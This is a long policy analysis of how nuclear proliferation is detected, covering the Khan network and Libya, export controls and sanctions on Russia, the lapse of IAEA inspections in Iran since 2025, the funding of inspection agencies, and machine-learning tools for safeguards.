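Libya had been secretly discussing its weapons with Britain and the United States for about six months, but had not set a date for their experts to visit. The visits began in autumn 2003. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and by early March 2004 the United States had shipped out all the centrifuges and related equipment.

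IAEA inspectors had found the components for the newer centrifuges still in their boxes. The delivery included no rotating parts, so Libya could not have built a complete centrifuge from it. Libya had received only about two of the 20 tonnes of uranium gas it had ordered. It had begun to install three groups of the older centrifuges but finished none of them, and it said it had never enriched any uranium. The IAEA found nothing to contradict this.

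The five containers held less than 1 per cent of the parts the full plant would have needed, but they were far more useful as evidence. Britain and the United States could now confront Libya with physical proof of its purchases without exposing all their informants. *Case Study*, a chapter on Libya by the same presidential commission that condemned the Iraq estimates, calls this proof a "critical factor" in Libya's decision to open its programmes to inspection.

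Other American officials were less certain. One said it was hard to reach a definitive conclusion about the cause, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. Libya had wanted better relations with the West since the late 1990s, mainly to attract investment, and the invasion of Iraq probably made it move faster. The commission adds that the nuclear programme's slow progress may have made it easier to abandon. On this evidence, the seizure probably had more effect on how soon and how fully Libya confessed than on the underlying decision.

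### What the watchers missed

The network was larger than the agencies tracking it had realised. In September 2004 South African police raided an engineering works near Johannesburg and found a two-storey steel system for an enrichment plant, designed to serve 1,000 centrifuges and packed in 11 freight containers for shipment to Libya. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* describes the operation as previously undetected. The IAEA had reported that May that Libyan engineers had studied supporting equipment for their plant in another African country. This may have been the same machinery. As police closed in, a member of the network allegedly sent a text message saying that "the bird must be destroyed, feathers and all", according to the Mail & Guardian (2006).

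Few members of Khan's network spent long in prison. Khan confessed on Pakistani television in February 2004, and the government pardoned him. Malaysia arrested the network's chief money man, Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, but had not put him on trial by March 2006. According to American RadioWorks, in 2007 a German defendant, Gotthard Lerch, was awaiting a retrial, and Swiss authorities dropped part of their case against the Tinners, a family of engineers. Courts convicted Lerch in 2008 and the Tinners in 2012.

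These cases suggest that convictions are a poor measure of how much smuggling takes place. Convictions depend on how much secret evidence governments are willing to show a court and on whether the conduct was a crime in the country where it happened.

### Could Libya have managed without Khan?

In 2023 RUSI could not identify any network quite like Khan's in the twenty years since the seizure. Controls may have improved, later networks may have stayed hidden, or proliferators may no longer need such a network.

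R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer who once advised the US State Department, argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge, a 1960s technology, without foreign help or controlled materials. He draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on formerly secret American and British government studies. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources, and access to technology had stopped being a real constraint by the 1980s. Since then, ordinary engineering has improved almost everywhere, while the centrifuge has stayed the same. Kemp therefore wants governments to concentrate on why states seek nuclear weapons.

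In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, Jenkins writes that this fundamental question has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. Defenders of export controls accept that controls rarely stop a determined state for good. They argue that controls delay a proliferator, make failure more likely, and force it to make purchases that expose it.

Some evidence suggests that foreign technology can slow a programme down, in which case denying it would help the proliferator. Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, cites Kemp's estimate that Pakistan's centrifuge design, which grew out of Khan's stolen plans, took six years to complete. Simpler machines that countries designed for themselves took two years on average. But Montgomery also points out that the states that seek help are often the least able to use it, so the comparison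 partly reflects differences between the countries.

Libya is a difficult case for Kemp's argument. From the early 1980s until 1992, Libyan technicians tried to develop a centrifuge with the help of one foreign expert, but by Libya's own account they never produced one that worked. All twenty countries in Kemp's history had at least worked on centrifuges. The history leaves out any country that never started because it expected to fail or get caught, so it cannot be used to work out how many states the controls discouraged.

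Customers of Khan's network had plenty of trouble with what they bought, which delayed Iran and North Korea but did not stop them. Much of what Khan sold was second-hand, and he had to replace some of it because the quality was so poor. The buyers also got little of the tacit knowledge, or skill learned by doing, that they needed to make the machines work. Iran recognised that its first centrifuge was a poor design but did not test a machine based on a new design until 2009. Even so, by 2023 it had developed at least ten models and enriched thousands of kilograms of uranium. North Korea chose a better design from Khan's range and was probably making the parts at home by 2009.

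### Do purchases give a buyer away?

Montgomery argues that Khan's sales helped those searching for secret weapons programmes. Khan's customers all used similar machines, so an order for particular parts became a warning sign, and exposing Khan also exposed his buyers.

Bollfrass's finding that analysts judged import-heavy programmes less accurately counts against this. For example, Good Authority reports that British and American intelligence watched Khan while he was still buying for Pakistan, but underestimated how fast Pakistan was progressing.

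The two claims are easier to reconcile if purchases are better evidence that a programme exists than of how far it has got. *Case Study* supports this reading. American analysts knew fairly accurately what nuclear equipment Libya had, but they misjudged what Libya could do with it. In 1999 they estimated that Libya could have a bomb by 2015 at the earliest. In 2001 they changed the date to 2007, which inspections later showed to be unrealistic. The commission blames a habit of assuming that a country can use the parts it buys, which arose partly because so much of the available intelligence concerned purchases. The same habit contributed to the error over Iraq's aluminium tubes.

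Whether controls raise the overall chance of discovery depends on how the proliferator responds. In the earlier example, a state that spent four years building and running a plant had a 76 per cent chance of being discovered. If controls stretched the work to six years and the yearly chance stayed at 0.3, the overall chance would rise to 88 per cent. But if the state avoided controls by making everything at home, and the lack of purchase records cut the yearly chance to 0.2, the overall chance over six years would be 74 per cent. The controls would then have delayed the state by two years without raising the overall chance of discovery.

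### What controls did to Russia's imports

Secret weapons programmes are too rare and too poorly documented to provide good statistics. There is much better data on Russia, although its war economy is not secret. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Japan and others banned exports of a wide range of goods to Russia. They gave priority to 50 types of goods that its weapons industry needs, from computer chips to machine tools.

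Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Trade sanctions*, used records of the export bans, Russian customs data and company accounts to compare imports before and after the bans, and to compare sanctioned goods with goods that remained legal to sell. Direct imports of the sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by more than half. Russia found other suppliers and routes for some of these goods, but its total imports of them were still down 27 per cent through 2023. Output fell by 14 per cent at Russian firms that had relied on those imports, and by a similar amount at firms in the military supply chain.

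*Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026), a study from the KSE Institute in Kyiv, suggests a larger effect on the priority goods. The value of Russia's imports of these goods fell by more than half for an extended period, even though the war had increased its need for them. China's share of these imports rose from 25–30 per cent before the war to 75–85 per cent. Russia managed to increase its imports of only one group of goods, computer-controlled machine tools and their components.

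The French study *Working Around Sanctions* (Emlinger and Lefebvre, 2025) reached a less encouraging conclusion. It compared import volumes in 2021 and 2023, and found that countries outside the sanctions had fully replaced the lost supply for at least two thirds of the priority goods. The studies disagree partly because Emlinger and Lefebvre give every type of product equal weight, while Risinger and Hilgenstock add up dollars, so a few expensive categories can dominate their total. Russia could have replaced most types of goods and still fallen far short on the ones it spent most on. But the French study also found that Russia's spending on all targeted goods rose after the invasion, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 per cent fall. Higher prices may explain part of the difference.

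The studies agree much more closely that Russia now pays higher prices. *From sanctions to price surges* (Korhonen and Simola, 2025) found that the prices of sanctioned goods rose, often drastically, even for goods from countries that had imposed no sanctions. More detailed figures appear in two press accounts of Bank of Finland research, The Moscow Times' *China Hikes Prices on Dual-Use Goods Exports to Russia* (2025) and Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*.

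| Source | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Moscow Times | Chinese prices to Russia for controlled goods, 2021–24 | Up 87%, against 9% for similar goods sold elsewhere |
| Ukrinform | Prices of controlled goods from 14 countries, 2021–24 | Up 75%, while other goods stayed the same |
| Emlinger and Lefebvre | Import prices of priority goods since the invasion | Up 122% |
| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia paid China in 2025, against China's other customers | About 300% more |
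| Risinger and Hilgenstock | What Russia paid all its suppliers, against world prices | Less than 50% more for most of the war |

A premium of 300 per cent means Russia paid China four times what other customers did. Russia was already paying China a premium in 2021, perhaps because it bought better products or smaller quantities, so sanctions can't explain all of the difference. Risinger and Hilgenstock make no claim about cause, and they warn that the results depend heavily on how analysts treat extreme prices and combine different products.

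Higher prices can also hide a fall in supply. By 2024 Russia was spending 76 per cent more on Chinese ball bearings than in 2021 but receiving 13 per cent fewer, so the price had roughly doubled.

Export controls have not stopped Russia from building weapons with foreign parts. It imported more than $22 billion of critical components in the first ten months of 2023, according to KSE Institute's *How Russia Continues To Import Components For Its Military Production*. The report also examined almost 2,800 foreign components from weapons destroyed or captured in Ukraine.

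### What the figures can't reveal

These studies measure recorded trade, and much of it is legal in the exporting country. A Chinese company that sells its own machine tools to Russia may not be breaking Chinese law. The figures therefore can't show what share of the trade is illicit, or what share of illicit trade the authorities catch.

Hong Kong took over much of the supply of two important types of chip after Western countries stopped selling them to Russia. Risinger and Hilgenstock suspect that many of these chips are still Western-made, but the trade records don't prove it. Western exports to Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates are so large that analysts can't separate the goods that travel on to Russia from ordinary trade. Russia has published no detailed trade data since 2022, and the Emirates' figures are missing. Goods that smugglers declare as something else would not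 show up correctly in any country's figures.

Counts of seizures, like lists of discovered programmes, include only what was found. If customs officers seize twice as many shipments this year, smuggling may have doubled or the officers may be searching better. A UN panel of experts documented North Korea's sanctions evasion for about 15 years, until Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024. Its reports are valuable evidence of how the trade works, but they cover only the cases that came to the panel's attention.

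The Russian results also may not apply directly to a secret weapons programme. A country at war needs components by the million, so a 27 per cent cut hurts. A secret programme may need only a few shipments to get through, but each one could lead someone to notice the programme. If officials seized one suspect shipment in ten, each independently of the others, a nuclear programme that needed 20 such shipments would still receive 18 on average, but it would face an 88 per cent chance of losing at least one. Seizures at that rate would barely reduce the programme's supplies, but they could still expose the programme if officials understood what they had found.

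A small biological programme might need only two suspect shipments, and would then have a 19 per cent chance of losing at least one. Economists have measured the effect of the controls on Russia, but nobody seems to have done the same for the Australia Group's biological controls. The case for the biological controls rests on individual orders, such as Iraq's for growth media.

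## What keeps detection working, and what weakens it?

Detection needs upkeep, and governments can quickly withdraw much of what it depends on. Inspectors need a legal right to enter sites and an unbroken record of their past measurements. They also need money, experienced staff and information from intelligence agencies. The risk of discovery deters a proliferator only if it believes discovery will have consequences. In Iran, several of these conditions have failed together since June 2025.

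### Iran before the strikes

Inspectors had been losing access in Iran for years before the bombing began. In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol and closed its centrifuge workshops to inspectors, so the IAEA doesn't know how many centrifuges Iran has. In September 2023 Iran barred about a third of the agency's most experienced Iran inspectors. The agency could send others, but they didn't know the plants as well.

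Inspectors still visited the declared enrichment plants and measured what they produced. The IAEA estimates that on 13 June 2025 Iran had 9,875 kg of enriched uranium, including 440.9 kg enriched up to 60 per cent. Weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90 per cent. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kg of the 60 per cent material and estimated the other 8 kg from the plants' operating records. The 440.9 kg contains up to 265 kg of uranium-235, or between ten and eleven significant quantities, which is why officials often say it could make ten bombs. No other non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty has accumulated uranium enriched to 60 per cent.

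### Two wars

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing the next day, and the United States struck three nuclear sites on 22 June. By the end of the month the agency had withdrawn all its inspectors, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation.

| Period | What inspectors could visit |
|---|---|
| Until 13 June 2025 | Declared plants, but no complementary access since 2021 |
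| Mid-June to late August 2025 | Nothing |
| Late August 2025 to February 2026 | Nearly all the undamaged plants at least once, and none of the bombed ones |
| 28 February to May 2026 | Nothing |
| June to November 2026 | Only the Bushehr nuclear power plant |

Access partly recovered after the first war. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for inspections, and two months later Iran said there had been 11 inspections since the end of August, according to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 20 November the IAEA's board demanded information about the uranium stockpile, and Iran cancelled the Cairo agreement the same day. But PBS reported that by late February 2026 inspectors had visited every undamaged facility except a power plant under construction.

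The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, and the IAEA stopped all verification there. Inspectors returned at the start of June, but only to Bushehr, which runs on Russian fuel and has never been the main worry. Later that month the two sides signed a 14-point memorandum to end the war, and the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said that inspections would go ahead, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). In its latest report, on 13 November, the agency said it still had no access to the bombed sites.

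The strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to have been operating. Much of the highly enriched uranium probably survived, according to Geo News (2026). In June 2026 the IAEA said it could give no information on the stockpile's "current size, composition or whereabouts", but it identified a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the material. In its *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2026), the Institute for Science and International Security lists other places where uranium may be buried, including Fordow and two sites in or near Natanz. It also criticises the IAEA for telling its members less in writing than Grossi has told journalists.

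### Why a gap can't simply be closed later

Inspectors use seals and cameras between measurements to maintain continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of how much nuclear material a state has and where it is. The agency has lost continuity of knowledge over all the declared material at the bombed plants. It aims to check highly enriched uranium every month, so by November 2026 it had missed about 17 checks in a row.

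Measuring the uranium again would show what Iran has on that day but wouldn't explain a shortfall. If inspectors came back and could account for only 90 per cent of the uranium enriched to 60 per cent, the missing 44 kg would contain about 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity. The agency's accounts would show the same shortfall whether a bomb had burst some containers, a collapsed tunnel had buried them, or someone had driven them away.

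A government with no secret weapons would also struggle to prove that it had none. Iraq destroyed its biological weapons in secret in 1991, then spent years unable to convince inspectors that they were gone.

Inspectors could count the centrifuges that Iran showed them, but nobody outside Iran has kept track of how many it has made since early 2021. Not knowing the number matters more when a country also has a stock of uranium enriched most of the way to weapons grade.

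Inspectors can sometimes reconstruct the lost history of a nuclear programme. After South Africa gave up its bombs and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, inspectors used old operating records to estimate how much highly enriched uranium it had made, and they found no sign that it was hiding any. But South Africa had changed its policy and opened its records and sites. Iran has done neither, and the strikes may have destroyed some of the records inspectors would need.

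### The plant nobody has inspected

Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day the agency's board ruled against Iran. Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June but had to cancel when the bombing began, and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in the Isfahan tunnel complex, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), but the agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

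In February 2026, satellite images showed regular vehicle traffic around the entrance to the tunnels. The IAEA asked to visit the tunnels and the plant, and Iran answered that both had come under illegal attack. The agency then offered to start by reviewing the plant's design with Iranian officials, in Tehran if they preferred. The second war began ten days after that offer.

The Isfahan plant does not fit neatly into a system that divides sites into declared and undeclared. Iran has met its most basic obligation by reporting that the plant exists, but inspectors know less about it than about many sites they have seen only in satellite images. Iran could also keep the plant secret for longer because it had returned to the older rule on reporting new facilities, which the IAEA says it had no right to do on its own.

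### Iran's reasons and the Western reply

Iran told the agency in February 2026 that attacks and threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable". In November it said talks on monitoring could not go ahead while the American president was publicly threatening more strikes on its nuclear sites, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). It also complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency must keep what it learns confidential.

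Iranian officials have added conditions for inspections over time. In August Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, said inspectors could not visit damaged sites without an approved procedure for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). By the end of November Iran also wanted a condemnation of the US-Israeli strikes, according to ANI's *Iran Rejects IAEA Inspection Demands, Seeks Condemnation of US-Israeli Strikes* (2026). Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said holding Iran responsible would be blaming the victim, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026).

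The United States, Britain, France and Germany reply that a safeguards agreement stays in force during a crisis. In a joint statement, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (UK government, 2026), they said that Iran hosts inspectors when it sees a benefit, as at Bushehr, and that no technical or safety problem keeps inspectors away from the other sites. They added that the board had found Iran in violation before the first strike. In November they accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

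Iran's argument is strongest for the uranium stockpile, because a report giving the stockpile's location could leak and give two hostile air forces a target. The argument is much weaker for undamaged sites, whose locations are public, and for a meeting in Tehran about design documents. Iran accepts that it still has obligations, and told the agency in November that it was committed to resuming full safeguards once conditions allowed.

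### Did force help or harm detection?

Inspectors could visit Fordow and Natanz until the day the bombing began, and they haven't been inside either since. Russia's ambassador to the IAEA made this point when blaming the United States for the breakdown in inspections, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Calls on Iran to Allow Inspections to Resume*. Asharq Al-Awsat also reported that the number of inspections in Iran fell by more than half in 2025. Inspectors had returned to nearly every undamaged plant before the second war ended that recovery. The timing strongly suggests that the attacks disrupted inspections, although Iran chose to keep inspectors out after the fighting stopped.

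Strikes may also discourage other governments from cooperating with inspectors. Iran had declared the enrichment plants that Israel and the United States bombed. A government that fears an attack could conclude that declaring a site helps an enemy find it. Iraq moved to secret enrichment after Israel bombed Osiraq, a declared reactor, although the Iraqi government may have wanted a bomb anyway.

Defenders of the strikes can answer that inspections were already giving a false sense of security. Inspectors could no longer monitor the centrifuge workshops, had unanswered questions about undeclared uranium, and did not know about another enrichment plant until Iran told them. Iran was also adding to a stockpile that it could have enriched further within weeks, and being able to watch it do so would have been little comfort. With its main plants wrecked, Iran would have to rebuild, and construction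 and purchasing are among the easier activities for satellites and intelligence agencies to detect. The strikes that killed Iran's supreme leader and other senior officials in February 2026 also suggest that foreign intelligence on Iran is very good.

Iraq after 1991 is the best precedent for this view, because a military defeat led to the most thorough inspections in the history of arms control. But the ceasefire terms gave the inspectors their access, and Iran has accepted no comparable terms.

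The two sides disagree mainly about the surviving uranium. In the earlier example, a state faced a 76 per cent chance of discovery over the four years it spent building and running a plant. If strikes forced it to start over, it would face the same risk again. But if it could recover a stock of highly enriched uranium and finish the enrichment in a single year at a small hidden plant, the chance of discovery during that year would be only 30 per cent.

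If Iran's uranium is under rubble, satellites would probably show any attempt to dig it out, and the strikes may have left inspectors in a tolerable position. If Iran moved even a tenth of it elsewhere, inspectors are much worse off than before the strikes. It is hard to tell from outside which happened, because the agency could see vehicles at Isfahan but not what they were carrying.

On the evidence so far, force clearly harmed inspection. Whether it harmed detection as a whole depends on intelligence that governments have not published. The strikes delayed Iran's ability to enrich uranium on a large scale, but that is a benefit of interdiction and would have to be weighed separately.

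### The disclosure dilemma

With inspectors shut out, governments rely more on their spies, and spies are reluctant to share what they know. The political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson examined this problem in *The Disclosure Dilemma* (2019). Suppose an intelligence agency learns from an informant that a state has hidden a plant in a certain building. Inspectors won't know where to look unless the agency tells them, but if they then ask to visit that building, the state will realise that someone has talked. The state may find the informant, and the agency may lose any other information the informant could have provided.

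Carnegie and Carson argue that an international organisation can ease the dilemma if it is good at keeping secrets. It can take a tip in private, check it with its own samples and images, and present a case that doesn't depend on the original source. They collected data on intelligence sharing with the IAEA and found that states shared more after the agency improved its protection of secrets. The number of suspected nuclear facilities also fell, but other powers the agency gained after the 1991 Gulf War may explain part of that fall.

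Sharing intelligence can also expose mistakes. The IAEA recognised the Niger documents as forgeries within weeks of getting copies from the United States. Israel stole part of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018 and shared the contents, which led inspectors to traces of uranium at places Iran had not declared. These findings contributed to the board's ruling in June 2025.

Carnegie and Carson acknowledge that the arrangement gives countries with large intelligence services a good deal of influence. These countries choose which suspicions to pass on, and can withhold those about friendly countries. Other members see the agency's conclusion but may never see the evidence that started the inquiry.

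An inspected state also has to trust the agency with its secrets, and Iran says it doesn't. Its concern has a precedent in Iraq, where US intelligence used UNSCOM's inspections to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security forces, according to American newspaper reports in 1999. The agency accepts secret information from Iran's enemies and holds detailed plans of Iran's nuclear sites, so it has to convince Iran that it doesn't pass Iranian secrets to those enemies. Washington's $20 million reward won't have made that easier, even though it was offered to informants in general.

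### After detection, what?

When Fred Iklé published the article *After Detection—What?* in 1961, negotiators were arguing about how many inspections and sensors an arms control treaty would need. Iklé thought they had neglected what would happen once somebody found a violation. The evidence might be ambiguous, allies might dispute it, and voters might not want to pay for new weapons or risk a war. A violator who expects this has little reason to fear being caught. In the 1930s, for example, Britain and France knew that Germany was rearming in breach of the Treaty of Versailles but did little about it.

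Some simple arithmetic shows how much the response matters. Let G be what a proliferator gains from a successful programme, C the penalty for getting caught, and p the chance of discovery over the life of the programme. If discovery also ends the programme, a proliferator that cheats can expect

(1 − p)G − pC

With p at 0.89, the ten-year figure used earlier, a penalty of just over 0.12G makes cheating a losing bet. But if the programme survives discovery, the proliferator keeps the gain either way and can expect

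G − pC

The penalty now has to exceed about 1.12G, roughly nine times as much as before. Even certain detection (p = 1) would reduce the required penalty only to G. Better detection can't make up for a response that leaves the programme running, unless the penalty is severe.

North Korea built a nuclear bomb even though its programme had been discovered, and Syria faced little penalty for its secret reactor beyond losing the building. The IAEA's board reported Syria to the UN Security Council in 2011, but the council took no action. Seeing a weak response to one violator may lead other governments to expect less punishment if they are caught.

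Iran complicates Iklé's argument because the response was strong. Iran has faced board resolutions, renewed UN sanctions and two wars, yet inspectors have less access than before. One explanation is that a penalty deters only if it depends on what the state does. If Iran's leaders expect more bombing whether or not they let inspectors in, the threat of bombing gives them no reason to let them in. The four Western governments would dispute this account, since they trace the crisis to more than two decades of poor Iranian cooperation. Russia and China have also given them little help, opposing all the recent resolutions against Iran.

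Iklé's question therefore also covers what a violator gains by admitting its violation. Libya gave up its programme and received better relations with the West. Iran has been offered a memorandum of general principles, and its government says it still expects to be attacked.

### Paying for inspections

*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) sets the IAEA's regular budget for 2026 at €442.1 million, the same as in 2025. The agency had asked for enough to keep up with prices, but its members refused, so it cut €51 million from its plans over two years. Verification gets €171.4 million a year, about 39 per cent of the operating budget. At the agency's own price adjustment of 3.8 per cent a year, that sum will buy about 7 per cent less in 2027 than in 2025.

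Some of the planned work has no regular funding. The agency put its 2026 verification needs, including equipment, at €223.7 million, and about 23 per cent of that depended on voluntary contributions. Salaries and benefits take up 74 per cent of the agency's operating budget, so it can't cut spending much for long without losing staff. In its *EU Statement on Agenda item 5*, the European Union warned that these real-terms cuts were unsustainable, but supported the 2027 budget for the sake of consensus.

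Late payment is the more urgent problem. Members still owed €124.2 million in regular contributions when the agency closed its 2025 accounts, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026). That is about 28 per cent of what it had billed them for the year. In June 2026 Grossi told the board that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August, and more than half of its members had not yet paid that year's contributions, according to the European Union's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). The agency faced a similar crisis in September 2023, when 44 per cent of members, including major donors, were in arrears. Grossi said then that he didn't know whether he could "open the shop in one month", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns*. Payments from members restored the agency's finances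 in 2024, according to the IAEA.

The agency kept operating after August 2026, and its inspectors were at Bushehr in mid-September. Nothing on the public record suggests that a lack of money caused the loss of access in Iran. A shortage would do more damage in countries that let inspectors in, by reducing visits, laboratory work and satellite image purchases. If Iran reopened its sites, the agency would need money at short notice for an unusually large job.

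The body that inspects for chemical weapons has a similar problem. In November 2026 it was missing a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid, and it might have to pause destroying banned munitions in Syria, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies* (Stricker, 2026) notes that the State Department itself has described two such agencies as directly advancing American national security.

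Voluntary contributions fill part of the gap in the IAEA's budget. Some governments insist on a tight regular budget and then pay separately for the programmes they consider vital, according to APLN's *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*. This funds work that might not happen otherwise, but it also lets rich members influence which work gets done. The IAEA would be better off with money that donors can't earmark, because it has to persuade Iran that it is independent.

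## What does AI add to detection?

The IAEA collects more data than its staff can examine and its budget is shrinking in real terms, so it has taken up AI mainly to save time. Its *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists AI among six strategic initiatives for the inspectorate and puts efficiency first among the aims. Most of the AI in this work is machine learning, in which software learns to recognise patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote.

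So far machine learning has worked best at known sites, where inspectors have many examples of normal activity. There is much less evidence that it can find a plant nobody has noticed.

### Camera footage

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, has to review thousands of hours of video from power stations and fuel plants for anything that doesn't match the operator's declarations. Most of the footage shows nothing of interest.

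*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inspectors can train themselves. Ready-made image software doesn't recognise the relevant objects, which vary from plant to plant, so the tool builds a separate model for each camera and each area of interest. A general-purpose vision model converts every image into numbers, and a small classifier learns to use those numbers to sort the images into relevant and irrelevant. An inspector labels a few images, and the software copies the labels to similar ones, then selects the most useful images for the inspector to label next.

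The European Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre, developed the tool. Its explainer, *The JRC explains* (2026), reports that the number of events needing close review over six months fell from 700 to 11. If each event took two minutes to review, that would reduce 23 hours of work to 22 minutes. Euratom is now introducing the tool across the EU. By mid-2025 the IAEA had authorised deep-learning review of camera images at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan. The IAEA plans to add the European tool to its review software.

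The 98 per cent figure measures the work saved, not how many diversions the tool would catch. The Joint Research Centre says the tool still detects everything that matters, but a small trial can't establish that. If software detected all 30 relevant events in a trial, its true miss rate could still be almost 10 per cent. Most of those events would also be routine, such as moving a fuel container, because real diversions are too rare to test on.

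Newer software lets an analyst search images by typing a description of an object. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of such a tool during a training exercise. The tool processed the images overnight. Participants liked it, which is encouraging but doesn't show how accurate it is.

Reviewing camera footage is the best-supported use of AI in safeguards, but the cameras are all in declared plants. This use can help find a hidden plant only indirectly, by giving inspectors more time for other work.

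### Satellite images

The IAEA bought 556 commercial satellite images in 2017, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. By 2025 it was buying five times as many. It also uses radar satellites, which can see through cloud and at night, and satellites that pass over the same site often.

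Software helps most with change detection. It lines up two images of the same place taken at different times, compares them pixel by pixel or object by object, and marks what has changed. An analyst then decides whether a new building matches what the state has declared.

AI can also uncover information about a known site that isn't visible in a single photograph. Iran was building a new facility deep inside a mountain near Natanz, where satellites couldn't see the work. Defense One (2021) reported that analysts at Stanford University used AI tools to track the construction workers instead. They could link changes in the number of workers to the excavation and to an explosion at Natanz the year before.

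Finding an unknown site is much harder, and published research has mostly addressed easier problems. Elliott, Shields and colleagues (2022), at Idaho National Laboratory, trained software to recognise nuclear power plants in the United States as a first step towards finding undeclared facilities. Lee and Song (2025) trained a model to pick out buildings and other artificial structures in images of well-known nuclear complexes. A centrifuge plant would be much harder to pick out because it can look like a warehouse.

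An earlier article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, explained that no automatic method could tell from images whether a site was making weapons. The visible signs are subtle, differ between sites, and may be deliberately hidden. Nothing published since appears to have overturned that judgement. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI. The IAEA's summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, recommends that the agency develop its own benchmarks for satellite image software, because a model that does well on ordinary pictures may do badly on nuclear sites.

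### Trade and company records

The best-known test of AI on trade data is *Signals in the Noise*, a two-year pilot project by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the Center for Advanced Defense Studies (C4ADS), an American research group. NTI supplied the nuclear expertise, and C4ADS gathered and analysed the data, all of it public, including trade records. Machine learning helped prepare the data and map which companies dealt with each other, so that analysts could look for risky companies they hadn't known about.

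The project reported four main results:

- Automated data preparation could save hundreds of hours of analysts' time.
- The new methods helped to identify about twice as many potentially high-risk companies and other entities as earlier manual work had.
- In a study of more than four million records, machine learning produced 50 new leads for further review.
- During the project, the US government added at least ten of the entities that these methods had identified to an export control list.

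The last result is the strongest, because it shows that officials took some of the same companies seriously. But a government can restrict a company on suspicion without proving that it broke the law. It is also unclear whether any of the ten came from the 50 leads, or whether officials already suspected them for other reasons.

Nobody has publicly confirmed that any of the 50 leads was a real case of illicit trade. Finding twice as many high-risk entities is an improvement only if the additional ones deserve suspicion. Nobody knows how many illicit deals the analysis missed, because nobody has a complete list of those in the records. The project showed that machine learning can generate plausible leads faster than people can, but it doesn't support NTI's prediction that in future "it may be impossible for a proliferator to evade detection".

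In January 2026 the IAEA listed tracking nuclear trade among the capabilities that still needed outside support, but it gave higher priority to general tools for AI and advanced analysis.

### Why most alarms are false

Illicit deals are so rare that even an accurate tool will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose a database holds 4 million trade records, of which 40 are illicit, and a tool flags 90 per cent of the illicit records and 0.1 per cent of the others. It will raise 36 correct alarms and about 4,000 false ones, so fewer than 1 per cent of its alarms will be correct.

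The tool would still be useful. An analyst who picked records at random would have to check about 100,000 to find one illicit deal, compared with about 112 if they checked only the tool's alarms. At half an hour each, checking all the alarms would take one person about a year. The danger is that someone treats an alarm as an accusation, even though most alarms would be false.

A second source of information can greatly improve the odds. Suppose analysts check the flagged companies against ownership records, which catches 80 per cent of the real cases and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the innocent ones. A third check, of payments, is equally accurate. If the errors in all three checks are independent, the results are as follows.

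| When analysts treat a record as suspicious | Illicit records caught | Innocent records flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade check flags it | 36 of 40 | About 4,000 | 0.9% |
| Trade or ownership check flags it | 39 of 40 | About 44,000 | 0.09% |
| Trade and ownership checks both flag it | 29 of 40 | 40 | 42% |
| All three checks flag it | 23 of 40 | Fewer than 1 | 98% |

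Requiring all three checks to agree makes nearly every alarm real, but it misses 17 of the 40 illicit records instead of four. *Artificial Intelligence and its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards* (Kim, 2024) describes this trade-off as a central problem for AI in safeguards. A system set to flag every diversion will also flag some states that are following the rules, and requiring more certainty will make it miss some states that are breaking them.

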